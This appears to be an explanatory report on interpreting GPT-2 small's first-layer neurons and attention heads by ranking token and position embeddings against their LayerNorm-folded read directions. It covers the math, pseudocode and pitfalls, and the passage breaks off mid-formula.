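# Ranking GPT-2's tokens and positions by embedding response to find what triggers a neuron or attention head

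## Embeddings, directions and responses in GPT-2

GPT-2 is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Given some text, it computes the probability that each entry in its vocabulary comes next. The smallest version has 36,864 neurons and 144 attention heads. Training set their weights without anyone choosing what each should do, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each one responds to. This research is called mechanistic interpretability.

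A neuron's trigger is the property of the input that reliably makes it active. An analyst can start looking for it with little computation, using only the model file. GPT-2 starts every computation from stored vectors, one for each word piece and one for each position in the text. A neuron multiplies its input by fixed weights, so the analyst can calculate how strongly each stored vector would push the neuron up or down, sort the results and look at the top of the list. Knittel, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, matched neurons to word pieces in much this way. Their list for neuron 186 of the first layer begins with "remarked", "commented", "complained" and "said", so a natural guess is that verbs of speaking trigger the neuron. How reliable such a guess is depends on how the model is built, which is described below for GPT-2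 small, the smallest of the four sizes.

### Tokens and the two embedding tables

Before GPT-2 computes anything, a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are frequent strings of characters. Radford, Wu and colleagues, who introduced the model in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, built the vocabulary by starting from the 256 possible values of a byte and repeatedly merging strings that often appear side by side, which gave 50,257 tokens. They blocked merges between different categories of character because otherwise the vocabulary included "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?" as separate entries. They made an exception for the space, so "dog" with a space in front and "dog" without one are different tokens.

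This affects how to read a ranked list. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) points out that a common word often has four versions, with or without a capital and with or without a leading space. Rarer words are split into pieces. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Libertarian", which can reach the model as "Liber" and "tarian". A high score for "tarian" applies only to that fragment, and the reader has to infer which word it belongs to.

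Each token has its own row of 768 learned numbers in a table called $W_E$. This row is the token embedding (or word embedding), and the whole table holds about 38.6 million numbers. A second table, $W_{pos}$, has a row of 768 numbers for each of the 1,024 positions that a token can occupy, counted from 0 to 1,023. These rows are the position embeddings. GPT-2 learned them in training along with everything else, so no formula gives the vector for position 200 in advance. For token $t$ at position $i$, the model starts from the sum

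$$x = W_E[t] + W_{pos}[i].$$

GPT-2 adds the same position vector to the embedding of whichever token is at that position. Nothing in the resulting 768 numbers marks which part came from the token and which from the position.

### The residual stream and the order of a block

Every later stage adds to this starting vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream. Each position in the text has its own stream. Each component takes its input from the stream through a linear projection (multiplication by a fixed matrix) and adds its output back. An added vector stays in the sum unless a later component adds something close to its negative. The token embedding is therefore still a term of the sum in the last layer, though the many terms added since may partly cancel it.

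GPT-2 small has 12 layers, also called blocks. Each applies LayerNorm, attention, LayerNorm and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), in that order. The MLP contains the neurons. LayerNorm brings a vector to a standard size by subtracting the mean of its 768 numbers and dividing by their standard deviation, then applies a learned gain and bias to each number. Radford and colleagues moved LayerNorm to the input of the attention and MLP parts, so it changes the copy of the stream that each part receives but not the stream itself.

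The order has a consequence for the first layer, which most analysts number 0. Its attention heads receive the normalised sum of token and position embedding and nothing else. Its neurons come after the heads, so the vector they receive (again normalised) is

$$W_E[t] + W_{pos}[i] + a,$$

where $a$ is what the first attention layer has just added. That extra term can carry information from anywhere earlier in the text. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, describes a first-layer neuron, number 704, whose input rises when the surrounding text contains words like "favour", "London" and "BBC" and falls when it contains "favor", "Texas" and "mom". An analyst who scored only the current token against this neuron's weights would miss that.

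### What a neuron computes

A neuron in GPT-2 has a vector of 768 input weights, one bias, an activation function and a vector of 768 output weights. There are 3,072 neurons per layer. If $\hat{x}$ is the normalised residual stream, the neuron computes

$$z = w_{in} \cdot \hat{x} + b, \qquad \text{activation} = \mathrm{GELU}(z).$$

The number $z$, which includes the bias, is the neuron's pre-activation. GELU multiplies $z$ by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. It maps 3 to almost exactly 3, 1 to 0.84, −1 to −0.16 and −3 to about −0.004, so a neuron whose pre-activation is well below zero contributes almost nothing. The activation then scales the neuron's output weights, and the MLP adds the result to the residual stream.

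The bias determines how much input a neuron needs to get above zero. Knittel and colleagues describe this in terms of logical OR and AND. Suppose the input weights are roughly the sum of several vectors, each standing for a concept. With a mildly negative bias, any one of these vectors in the stream is enough to activate the neuron (an OR). A more negative bias requires two or more of them together (an AND). These two neurons could have identical input weights, and so identical rankings of the vocabulary, but behave quite differently on text, so an analyst should keep the bias beside the ranking.

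### What an attention head computes

Each layer has 12 attention heads, which move information from one position to another. At the current position, a head multiplies the normalised stream by a matrix to get a query, a vector of 64 numbers. At the current position and every earlier one, it computes a key and a value in the same way, with two other matrices. The dot product of the query with a key, divided by 8 (the square root of 64), is the attention score for that position. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The head averages the values with these weights, multiplies the average by a fourth matrix, the output matrix, to get 768 numbers, and adds these to the stream at the current position.

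Elhage and colleagues stress that these operations separate into two halves. The query and key determine which positions the head takes information from, and the value and output determine what it takes and where in the stream it puts it. The 12 heads in a layer work independently, and their outputs add together. Ranking tokens by how strongly they draw a head's attention involves only the query and key. Once the query $q$ is fixed, the score for an earlier position depends on the stream there only through its dot product with a single 768-number vector, $W_K q$, where $W_K$ is the key matrix. For a fixed query, the head therefore works much like a neuron, but its vector changes whenever the query does.

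### Directions, responses and kernels

A direction is an arrow in the 768-dimensional space that embeddings and the residual stream share, written as a list of 768 numbers. The dot product of two directions is the sum of the products of their matching entries. It also equals the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so it is large and positive when the arrows are long and point the same way, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when they are more than 90 degrees apart.

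Elhage and colleagues observe that, setting LayerNorm aside, one could rotate the whole residual stream, together with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. On that view, meaning attaches to the directions that the components' weights pick out, and a single coordinate, such as the 300th number of an embedding, has no meaning of its own.

The read direction of a neuron or attention head is the vector whose dot product with the normalised stream gives the neuron's input, or the head's attention score for a fixed query. For a neuron, this is the vector of input weights, adjusted to absorb LayerNorm's fixed operations. The embedding response is the dot product of one token or position embedding with a read direction.

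In an invented example with 3 dimensions instead of 768, the read direction is (2, −1, 0). Token A has the embedding (1, 0, 3) and token B has (0, 2, 1), so their responses are 2 and −2. Position 5 has the embedding (0.5, 0, 0) and the response 1. When token A is at position 5, the model adds the two embeddings to get (1.5, 0, 3), whose dot product with the read direction is 3, the sum of the separate responses. This always holds because the dot product distributes over addition, so one can score tokens and positions separately instead of scoring all 51 million pairs.

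For a first-layer neuron with prepared read direction $w$ and prepared bias $b$, the full pre-activation is

$$z = \frac{W_E[t]\cdot w + W_{pos}[i]\cdot w + a\cdot w}{s} + b.$$

The first two terms in the numerator are embedding responses, and the third is the attention layer's contribution. The LayerNorm scale $s$ is the standard deviation by which LayerNorm divides, and it depends on the token, the position and $a$. Each response is only one term of the neuron's input, so whether a high response activates the neuron also depends on the other two terms, on $s$ and on the bias.

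Each read direction $w$ yields two lists: the embedding responses of all 50,257 tokens, called its word-embedding kernel, $W_E w$, and the responses of all 1,024 positions, called its positional-embedding kernel, $W_{pos} w$. Analysts usually draw the positional kernel as a curve because positions have a natural order. Neither name seems to be standard, so both are best taken as definitions. "Kernel" here means a list of weights in which one looks up the entry for a given token or position. In linear algebra, the word instead means the set of vectors that a matrix sends to zero, and in kernel methods, such as support vector machines, it means a function that measures the similarity of two data points.

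A third sense of "kernel" is easy to confuse with the positional-embedding kernel. Gibson defines an attention head's positional kernel as the attention the head would give each earlier position if all tokens were alike. That kernel is a set of positive weights that add up to 1, while a positional-embedding kernel is a list of raw dot products, many of which can be negative.

The word-embedding kernel can be confused with another ranked list of tokens, which comes from multiplying $W_E$ by a neuron's output weights. This second list is possible because GPT-2 uses $W_E$ twice, at the start to embed tokens and at the end to turn the finished stream into a score for each possible next token. It shows which tokens the neuron makes more likely to come next. Gurnee and colleagues used this method on retrained copies of GPT-2 and found, for instance, a neuron that raises the probability of the numbers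 from 1700 to 2050, presumably as years. The word-embedding kernel comes from the input weights instead and concerns tokens already in the text.

### Why rank from the weights

A ranking of this sort needs no corpus and no run of the model. Scoring every token against all 3,072 first-layer neurons takes about 154 million dot products, which a computer can do as a single matrix multiplication. It also covers rare tokens on the same footing as common ones: a token that a sample of text never contains still has its row in $W_E$. (The footing is not quite as equal as it sounds, since a token that hardly occurred in training may have a poorly trained embedding, and such embeddings can reach extreme lengths and crowd the top of a list.)

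Researchers more often describe a neuron by running the model over a large body of text and collecting the passages on which the neuron is most active. These passages show how the neuron responds to real input, including the effects of context and LayerNorm, but they cover only what the text contains. A ranking computed from the weights covers every token, though it doesn't show how the neuron responds to a token in a sentence.

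Some neurons never activate on the text an analyst collects, so there are no example passages to study. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) found that in some layers of the largest OPT model they studied, which has 66 billion parameters, more than 70% of the neurons never activated on a large and varied collection of text. That figure does not carry over directly to GPT-2. OPT's activation function is exactly zero for negative input, which gives "never active" a precise meaning, while GPT-2's activation function, GELU, has no such cutoff. Still, an analyst can examine a neuron's weights even when no text in the corpus activates it.

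Recent evidence from larger models is mixed on whether plain rankings produce good descriptions. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, also argue for starting from weights, because choosing inputs introduces bias and takes computation. Their method, tested on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, splits a neuron's weight vector into several directions, each aligned with a small set of tokens. In head-to-head comparisons, descriptions built from these directions won two to three times as often as descriptions built from activating texts. The weights alone can't be credited with this result, because the language model that wrote the descriptions saw activating examples as well as top tokens. Avrahamy and colleagues also tried a much simpler method on Gemma-2, which takes the top tokens of the raw weight vector, masks them and takes the next ones,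 but it did no better than chance.

They tested layers 4 and 18 of Gemma-2, however, where a neuron receives the output of many earlier components. GPT-2's first layer should be easier because there is only one attention layer between the embeddings and the neurons. Knittel and colleagues did find strong similarities between neuron weights and token embeddings there. They also found them in GPT-2's last layer, but suggest a different reason, which is that the residual stream already points toward the tokens the model is about to predict. A ranking for a last-layer neuron may therefore list candidates for the next word, even though it is computed from the neuron's input weights.

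## Preparing the direction a neuron reads

Before scoring embeddings with a neuron's stored input weights, an analyst needs to convert them. The stored weights multiply the output of LayerNorm, which stretches some of the 768 coordinates and shrinks others, but the rows of $W_E$ and $W_{pos}$ enter the stream before LayerNorm. The converted weights give the same result when they multiply the stream itself. Researchers call this conversion folding because it moves LayerNorm's fixed operations into the neuron's weights and bias.

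### Folding LayerNorm into the weights

*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) treats LayerNorm's mean subtraction, division, gain and bias as four separate steps. For a stream vector $x$, they give

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mathrm{mean}(x)\,\mathbf{1}}{s(x)} + \beta,$$

where $\gamma$ is the gain, $\beta$ is LayerNorm's bias, $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of 768 ones and $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. In computing the LayerNorm scale $s(x)$, GPT-2 adds a tiny constant to the variance to prevent division by zero. Of the four steps, only the division uses a factor that changes with the input in a way no fixed matrix can reproduce.

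Let $w_{in}$ and $b_{in}$ be the neuron's input weights and bias as stored. Its pre-activation is $z = w_{in}\cdot \mathrm{LN}(x) + b_{in}$. Multiplying an entry of the stream by its gain and then by its weight is the same as multiplying it once by their product, so we can write $u = \gamma \odot w_{in}$ and get

$$z = \frac{u\cdot\big(x - \mathrm{mean}(x)\,\mathbf{1}\big)}{s(x)} + w_{in}\cdot\beta + b_{in}.$$

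The mean subtraction can move from the stream to the weights as well. Both $\mathrm{mean}(x)\sum_k u_k$ and $\mathrm{mean}(u)\sum_k x_k$ equal the product of the two sums divided by 768, and therefore

$$u\cdot\big(x - \mathrm{mean}(x)\,\mathbf{1}\big) = u\cdot x - \mathrm{mean}(u)\sum_k x_k = \big(u - \mathrm{mean}(u)\,\mathbf{1}\big)\cdot x.$$

This leaves a prepared read direction and a prepared bias:

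$$w = u - \mathrm{mean}(u)\,\mathbf{1}, \qquad b = b_{in} + w_{in}\cdot\beta, \qquad z = \frac{w\cdot x}{s(x)} + b.$$

Every step here is exact. Suppose we replace every neuron's weights with the prepared ones, do the same for the other matrices that take their input from a LayerNorm, and reduce LayerNorm itself to subtracting the mean and dividing by the scale. Then every pre-activation in the model, and therefore every output probability, stays the same for every input, apart from rounding.

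Multiplying $w_{in}$ by the gain has to come before subtracting the mean, because unequal gains generally give a centred vector a nonzero mean again. The dot product with LayerNorm's bias has to use the original $w_{in}$, not $w$, because the model adds the bias after centring and applying the gain. Each block has two LayerNorms with separate gains and biases, and the one before the MLP is the one that applies to neurons.

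Skipping the mean subtraction adds $\mathrm{mean}(u)$ times the sum of the token's 768 embedding entries to the score of token $t$. Tokens whose entries have a large sum then move up or down the list, even though LayerNorm removes that part of the stream before the stream reaches the neuron. The mistake is easy to overlook because the list can still look sensible.

Many analysts also subtract the mean from each row of $W_E$ and $W_{pos}$. This changes no response, because the entries of $w$ now add up to zero. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, argues for doing it anyway because the stored vectors then contain only what some later component could receive, which makes their lengths meaningful. Centring also makes the scale simpler to calculate, since $s(x)$ for a centred vector is its length divided by $\sqrt{768}$ (about 27.7).

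A library usually does this work. TransformerLens, an open-source Python library for interpretability, has one function in its *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* that folds LayerNorm and another that centres everything that writes to the stream. Until recently, the library applied both whenever someone loaded GPT-2. The new loader in version 3 keeps the raw weights unless the user calls `enable_compatibility_mode()`, so someone who moves older code to it without adding that call will rank tokens with unprepared weights.

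*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) uses "folding" slightly differently. It treats the standard deviation as a constant and absorbs it into the folded matrix along with the gain and the centring. This is algebraically correct for any single input, but the matrix then differs between inputs. Ranking the whole vocabulary requires the same read direction for all inputs, so this report keeps the division by the standard deviation separate.

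### The pre-activation of a first-layer neuron

For a first-layer neuron, $x$ is the sum of the two embeddings and the attention output $a$, so the prepared formula becomes

$$z = \frac{w\cdot W_E[t] + w\cdot W_{pos}[i] + w\cdot a}{s} + b, \qquad s = s\big(W_E[t] + W_{pos}[i] + a\big).$$

The numerator splits into these terms because dot products distribute over addition. The embedding responses can be computed from the weights alone, but the attention term also depends on the text. Part of the attention term is the same for every text, because each head adds a bias to its values and its attention weights sum to 1, so averaging leaves that bias unchanged. TransformerLens has an option to collect these biases into the layer's output bias for this reason. Their constant contribution has to stay in the numerator because, unlike $b$, it is divided by $s$.

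The Pythia models don't have this attention term. Wang notes that they run attention and the MLP in parallel from the same input, so a head can't feed the neurons in its own layer.

The scale does not split in the same way. Its square is a variance, and the variance of a sum includes covariances. Writing $e$ and $p$ for the token and position embeddings and leaving out the tiny constant,

$$s^2 = \mathrm{Var}(e) + \mathrm{Var}(p) + \mathrm{Var}(a) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(e,p) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(e,a) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(p,a).$$

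The scale has no separate token part to match the token part of the numerator, even if all three covariances are zero, because the square root of a sum of variances is not the sum of their square roots. Kamoda and colleagues found that the covariance between token and position embeddings is small, with a mean absolute value 46 times smaller than the mean variance of a token embedding. The other two covariances, which involve $a$, depend on the text.

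The term $w\cdot a/s$ is exactly what attention contributes to the sum, but it doesn't equal the effect of removing attention's output, because that would also change $s$ and therefore the token and position terms. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured this discrepancy at the final LayerNorm, just before the output scores. For each attention head in GPT-2 small, they compared the head's term under a frozen scale with the change in the correct token's score when they removed the head's output. The two differed by 49% of the average effect. That figure is specific to heads and the final LayerNorm, so it can't be applied to first-layer neurons, but a discrepancy of this kind arises at every LayerNorm.

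### Three ways to treat the scale

The simplest treatment ignores the scale $s$ and ranks tokens by $w\cdot W_E[t]$. Ignoring $s$ can change the order, because the ranking compares inputs that contain different tokens, and each input has its own $s$. Wang argues that the scale doesn't matter for a different comparison, between components at one position. There, $s$ multiplies every component alike, so it can't change which one contributes most to a given neuron.

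Kamoda and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.63 across the vocabulary between a token's frequency and the variance of its embedding, so rare tokens tend to have longer embeddings. A long embedding has a large positive or negative dot product with almost any direction it isn't perpendicular to. Ignoring the scale therefore pushes rare tokens toward both ends of the list. When Kamoda and colleagues applied LayerNorm to the token embeddings alone, the embeddings all became the same length. Inside the model the correction is only partial, because the position and attention vectors also contribute to $s$.

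A better treatment uses an average. Dividing every response by one typical value of $s$ leaves the ranking as it was, though it does put the responses into the same units as the bias, so that one can judge whether a response is large enough to matter. To correct the ranking as well, one can keep each token's own variance and average only over the rest:

$$s_t \approx \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(W_E[t]) + \overline{\mathrm{Var}(W_{pos})} + \overline{\mathrm{Var}(a)}}.$$

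An informal attempt to reverse-engineer GPT-2 small's first layer shows roughly how much error remains. The analyst studied attention heads, whose input has no $a$ term, and scaled tokens using the average position variance and positions using the average token variance. In an example for one head and one query, the approximate attention scores were consistently 0.5 to 1 lower than the true ones. The example's tokens included " 19" and " century", whose embeddings vary less than average, so the average scale was too large and shrank the position terms too much.

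The analyst argued that this does little harm in an attention head. A softmax depends only on differences between scores, so an error shared by all positions cancels. Errors that vary between positions can still matter. If the softmax receives scores in these units, a difference of 0.5 in the error changes the ratio of two attention weights by a factor of about 1.65. Still, Gibson tested a related approximation, which gives keys separate token and position parts, on six first-layer heads. It typically moved only about 5% of the attention to different positions, which supports the view that this kind of error does little harm.

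A neuron has no softmax to cancel anything, so its activation depends on the value of the pre-activation that goes into GELU. A small error in that value matters most near zero. For example, if the numerator divided by the true scale is 3 and the prepared bias is −2.5, the pre-activation is 0.5 and the activation is about 0.35. Using an average scale that is 20% too large changes the 3 to 2.5, so the pre-activation and activation both become 0. The token's rank might hardly change, but the neuron is now predicted to be inactive instead of somewhat active.

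Baroni and colleagues in effect tested the average much more harshly, by replacing the standard deviation with a fixed number in GPT-2's LayerNorms. The model was ruined beyond repair when they did this everywhere at once, so they changed one LayerNorm at a time, with further training in between. This worked, and GPT-2 small ended with a loss of 3.08 on held-out web text, against 3.01 for a copy that had the same amount of extra training and kept its LayerNorms. The loss jumped most when they changed the LayerNorms in front of the MLPs. That could be because neurons are more sensitive than heads, or because they always changed those LayerNorms first. The failure across the whole model also doesn't show that an average is useless for one neuron in the first layer, because errors build up over 12 layers.

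Baroni and colleagues' retrained models replace $s$ with a constant, so the pre-activation is exactly a sum of separate token, position and attention terms plus a bias. A ranking from such a model needs no correction, but it describes a neuron in the retrained model. Baroni and colleagues warn that this model's internals are similar but not identical to the original's.

Averages work worst at the start of the text. Kamoda and colleagues found that the embedding's variance is exceptionally high at the first position and nearly constant over most others. It makes sense to leave position 0 out of the average and treat it separately.

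The most accurate treatment computes the scale $s$ for each token and position. Kamoda and colleagues did this for the first layer's attention heads, where $s$ depends only on the token and position. With centred embeddings, the squared length of $e + p$ is $|e|^2 + |p|^2 + 2\,e\cdot p$, so the scales for all 51 million pairs can be computed from the squared length of each embedding and one matrix product of $W_E$ with the transpose of $W_{pos}$. The product takes about 40 billion multiplications, a small amount of work for a modern graphics card.

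For neurons, that calculation still leaves out $a$. Gibson treats the scale in front of the first MLP as a function of position and current token only, on the grounds that it varies little once those two are fixed. If so, one can measure $s$ for a given token and position in a few texts and reuse it. Doing this for 50,257 tokens requires running the model many times, which removes much of the appeal of working from weights. A reasonable compromise is to rank the vocabulary with the averaged $s_t$, compare the result with the uncorrected ranking, and compute exact pre-activations on real text for the tokens that matter.

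### Input weights are not output weights

This preparation only works if the analyst starts from the neuron's input weights. The output weights also have 768 numbers, so the code won't raise an error if the analyst uses them by mistake.

A neuron in GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, shows how the two can lead to different conclusions. Researchers found it by comparing two prompts that were the same except that one was about an apple and the other a lemon. The model predicted " an" after the apple prompt and " a" after the lemon prompt. Copying only the activation of neuron 892 in layer 31 from the apple run into the lemon run restored half of the difference between the scores of " an" and " a". The neuron's output weights have a much larger dot product with the embedding of " an" than with those of other tokens. Across about 10 million tokens of text, the model predicted " an" more often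 when the neuron was more active.

The neuron known as the " an" neuron is triggered by text where "an" fits as the next word, and its output then makes that word more likely. In the passages that activate it most, the activation peaks on the token before " an". The match with its output weights shows only what the neuron promotes.

The researchers also looked briefly at the input weights, which point toward " an" too, though less strongly. They suggested that the neuron partly boosts a signal already there. This fits Knittel and colleagues' explanation of the matches they found in GPT-2's last layer. For a neuron this late in the model, the input list and the output list can have the same top token, so someone who mixes them up may not notice. A first-layer neuron works mostly on tokens already in the text, so its output list could have little to do with its trigger.

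### A few lines of code and a check

The following pseudocode prepares the direction for neuron $j$ of the first layer from the stored weights, computes both kernels, and checks the formula on a real text.

```
w_in = W_in[:, j]                    # input weights, not W_out[j, :]
u    = gain * w_in                   # gain of the LayerNorm before the MLP
w    = u - mean(u)
b    = b_in[j] + dot(w_in, ln_bias)  # uses the original w_in

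token_kernel    = W_E   @ w          # 50,257 responses
position_kernel = W_pos @ w          # 1,024 responses

# run the model on a text and save attn_out and preact in layer 0
for i, t in enumerate(tokens):
    a = attn_out[i]                  # includes the output bias
    x = W_E[t] + W_pos[i] + a
    s = sqrt(mean((x - mean(x))**2) + 1e-5)
    z = (token_kernel[t] + position_kernel[i] + dot(a, w)) / s + b
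    assert abs(z - preact[i, j]) < 0.001
```

The check should pass at every position, including position 0, because the formula is exact when $s$ comes from the full vector. If it fails, the pattern of differences usually indicates the cause. The same difference at every position means the prepared bias is wrong, most likely because the LayerNorm bias is missing or was multiplied by $w$ instead of $w_{in}$. A difference that is constant only after multiplying by $s$ suggests the attention output lacks its bias. If the differences vary irregularly from token to token, the likely causes are a missing mean subtraction, the gain of the wrong LayerNorm, or output weights used in place of input weights.

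## Ranking the vocabulary

Given the direction $w$, a single matrix multiplication, $W_E w$, scores all 50,257 tokens. In *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) scored neurons this way, mostly in GPT-2 medium. They read only the highest-scoring tokens because the full list is too long to read.

Their printed examples, on topics such as media, months and organs, look better than a typical neuron would. These examples were chosen from the roughly 5% of neurons for which at least 15 of the top 100 tokens for the input weights are also in the top 100 for the output weights. Sorting by any direction, even a random one, puts some tokens at the top of the list, so most of the work comes after sorting.

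### Reading a sorted list

High-scoring tokens raise the pre-activation and low-scoring tokens lower it. To find out which end of the list matters, an analyst can estimate the pre-activation for a token with the median response, using the bias, a typical scale, and average position and attention terms. If the result is well below zero, most tokens leave the neuron inactive and the triggers are at the top. A token at the bottom might lower the pre-activation from −2 to −4, but the activation stays close to zero. If the median token already activates the neuron, the tokens at the bottom matter more because they switch it off.

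In a related experiment, Dar and colleagues trained the last three layers of GPT-2 small to judge film reviews and scored the vocabulary against the change in the weights. Words such as "amazing", "masterpiece" and "incompetence" often had very high or very low scores. This happened for the neurons' input weights and the attention layers' query, key and value matrices, but not for the weights that write to the residual stream.

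The next step is to merge versions of the same word. In Knittel and colleagues' list for neuron 192 of the first layer, the six tokens are "being", "Being", "Having", "be", "Be" and "beings", nearly all forms of "be" or "have". A simple script can remove leading spaces from the tokens, convert them to lower case, group the matching entries, and show each group's highest score and how many of its versions rank near the top.

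When several versions of a word rank near the top, they shouldn't count as independent evidence. In a comment on *we found an neuron in gpt 2*, the write-up of the " an" neuron, a reader suggested that a neuron may match several versions simply because their embeddings are similar. Knittel and colleagues found high dot products between the versions of "the". A neuron that matches one version will therefore tend to match the others, whether or not they matter in the model's computation.

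Merging can also hide what a neuron responds to. An informal study of GPT-2 small's embedding weights found that tokens with and without a leading space form two clearly separate clusters. If a read direction has a component along the line between the clusters, it favours one cluster across the whole vocabulary. If 90 of a neuron's top 100 tokens lack a leading space, the neuron may respond to word endings, or to words that follow a bracket or a line break, and the merged list would not show this. Capitals can matter too, as with "may" and "May". It is safer to count how many top tokens in the raw list have a leading space or a capital before merging.

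### The shape of the distribution

The top 20 tokens are hard to interpret without knowing how far they stand out from the rest, so it helps to plot all 50,257 responses as a histogram. If the responses followed a normal distribution, about 68 tokens would lie more than three standard deviations above the mean, and the highest would lie a little over four above it, so a top token at 4.2 is unremarkable. A few dozen tokens at eight or ten standard deviations, with a gap below them, would suggest that the neuron responds selectively to a small set of words. If the responses fall off smoothly, any cutoff, such as the top 20, is arbitrary.

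Avrahamy and colleagues describe the shape with two statistics. For responses $r$ with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, these are

$$\text{excess kurtosis} = \mathrm{mean}\!\left[\left(\frac{r-m}{\sigma}\right)^4\right] - 3, \qquad \text{skewness} = \mathrm{mean}\!\left[\left(\frac{r-m}{\sigma}\right)^3\right].$$

Excess kurtosis is zero for a normal distribution and grows when a few extreme values account for much of the spread. Skewness is positive when the extreme values are mostly high and negative when they are mostly low.

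To test whether kurtosis identifies neurons with a single meaning, they measured it in neurons that other researchers had each tied to one concept. The median concept neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90% of randomly chosen neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and 95% in OLMo-7B. During OLMo-2's training, the median kurtosis started near zero and rose sharply early on. All these measurements used output weights, so they only suggest that the same would hold for input weights.

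For a trained model, a better test is whether the neuron's excess kurtosis exceeds that of a few hundred random directions scored against the same $W_E$, rather than whether it exceeds zero. Token embeddings differ in length, so a random direction's dot products with them have positive excess kurtosis even if the embeddings' directions are unremarkable.

The bias offers a more natural cutoff than any fixed number of tokens. An analyst can convert each response into an estimated pre-activation and count the tokens whose estimate is above zero. A description based on the top 20 tokens would be nearly complete for a neuron with 12 such tokens but badly misleading for one with 9,000.

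### Dot product, cosine or scaled response

So far the score has been the plain dot product. There are two common alternatives, the cosine and the scaled response:

$$\cos_t = \frac{w\cdot W_E[t]}{|w|\,|W_E[t]|}, \qquad \text{scaled}_t = \frac{w\cdot W_E[t]}{s_t},$$

where $s_t$ is the approximate LayerNorm scale that keeps each token's own variance and averages over everything else.

The three scores differ in how much they correct for the length of the token embedding. The cosine ranking would be exactly right if the token embedding were alone in the stream, because LayerNorm would then divide by a fixed multiple of its length. The dot-product ranking would be right if the embedding's length had no effect on LayerNorm's scale. In GPT-2 the token embedding shares the stream with a position embedding and the attention output, so the scaled response falls between the two. It is closer to the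 cosine when the token embedding makes up most of the variance.

An invented example in four dimensions shows how much this can matter. The folded read direction is $w = (2, -1, -1, 0)$, the bias is −2, and there is no attention term. The position embedding $p = (1, 0, 0, -1)$ has a response of 2. The entries of every vector add up to zero, so subtracting the mean has no effect.

| Token | Embedding | Dot product | Cosine | With position, scaled | Pre-activation |
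|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, −1, 0, 0) | 3 | 0.87 | 4.08 | 2.08 |
| B | (3, 1, −1, −3) | 6 | 0.55 | 2.74 | 0.74 |
| C | (0, 1, 0, −1) | −1 | −0.29 | 0.82 | −1.18 |

B has the larger dot product with $w$, but A ranks first after LayerNorm. Adding $p$ to B gives (4, 1, −1, −4), whose dot product with $w$ is 8. The variance of its entries is 34/4 = 8.5 and the standard deviation is 2.92, so the scaled result is 2.74. Adding $p$ to A gives (2, −1, 0, −1), with a dot product of 5 and a standard deviation of 1.22, so the scaled result is 4.08. B ranks lower because its own length increases the standard deviation that LayerNorm divides by.

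C changes sign for a different reason, because the position adds 2 to its own response of −1. The numerator is then 1, which scales to 0.82, and the bias lowers it to −1.18. GELU turns the three pre-activations into about 2.04, 0.57 and −0.14, so A activates the neuron strongly, B weakly, and C hardly at all.

The order can change again at another position. With $-p$ in place of $p$, the scaled results are 1.41 for A, 2.53 for B and −4.24 for C, so B ranks first again. The example exaggerates the effect because B and $p$ overlap far more than typical token and position embeddings in GPT-2. Still, LayerNorm divides the position's response along with the token's, so a favourable position helps short embeddings more than long ones. The ranking is worth repeating with a high and a low position response to check whether the top tokens change.

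Dar and colleagues leave LayerNorm out of their analysis, arguing that it changes only the magnitude of an update, not its direction. But a ranking compares magnitudes across tokens, so normalisation can change the order, as it does for A and B.

For a first-layer neuron, the scaled response is the best default because it is closest to what the neuron receives. The cosine is more useful for judging how closely a token embedding matches a neuron's weights and for comparing neurons whose weight vectors differ in length.

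### Subtracting the mean embedding

Some analysts subtract the average token embedding $\mu$ from every row of $W_E$ before ranking. This differs from LayerNorm's mean subtraction, which takes the average of the 768 entries within one vector. Here the average is over the 50,257 tokens, separately for each entry. The effect on the dot product is

$$(W_E[t]-\mu)\cdot w = W_E[t]\cdot w - \mu\cdot w.$$

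The last term is the same number for every token, so all the scores shift together and the order stays the same.

The cosine ranking can change because the subtraction alters the length of each embedding by a different amount. In the example above, the average of the three embeddings is (1.33, 0.33, −0.33, −1.33), with a response of 2.67. Subtracting this average from each embedding gives dot products of 0.33 for A, 3.33 for B and −3.67 for C, so their ranking by dot product stays the same. The cosines become 0.07 for A, 0.54 for B and −0.96 for C. A had the highest cosine before the subtraction but is now well below B.

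This matters in practice for GPT-2, whose average embedding is much longer than it would be if the entries varied randomly around zero, according to the informal study. Anyone who publishes a cosine ranking should therefore say whether they subtracted $\mu$. The model never subtracts it, so the neuron's numerator includes $\mu\cdot w$, and anyone who removed that term has to add it back before estimating a pre-activation.

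Subtracting $\mu$ does change the order by dot product when one ranks neurons for a given topic instead of tokens for a given neuron, because each neuron has its own value of $\mu\cdot w$. Dar and colleagues averaged the embeddings of a few related tokens, such as "cm", "kg" and "inches", and looked for the neurons whose weights had the largest dot product with the average. They found the results easier to interpret when they subtracted the mean embedding first.

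### How length and frequency distort the list

An unscaled ranking favours rare tokens at both ends because their embeddings tend to be longer. The informal study gave a concrete demonstration of what length can do. The analyst removed all of GPT-2's layers, which leaves a model that scores each token by the dot product of its embedding with the embedding of the input token. In effect, every token embedding serves as a read direction for the whole vocabulary. Almost every token came first in its own list, but there were exceptions. For some token $u$, a different token $v$ came first because its embedding pointed in nearly the same direction and was longer. This happens whenever

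$$|v|\cos\theta > |u|,$$

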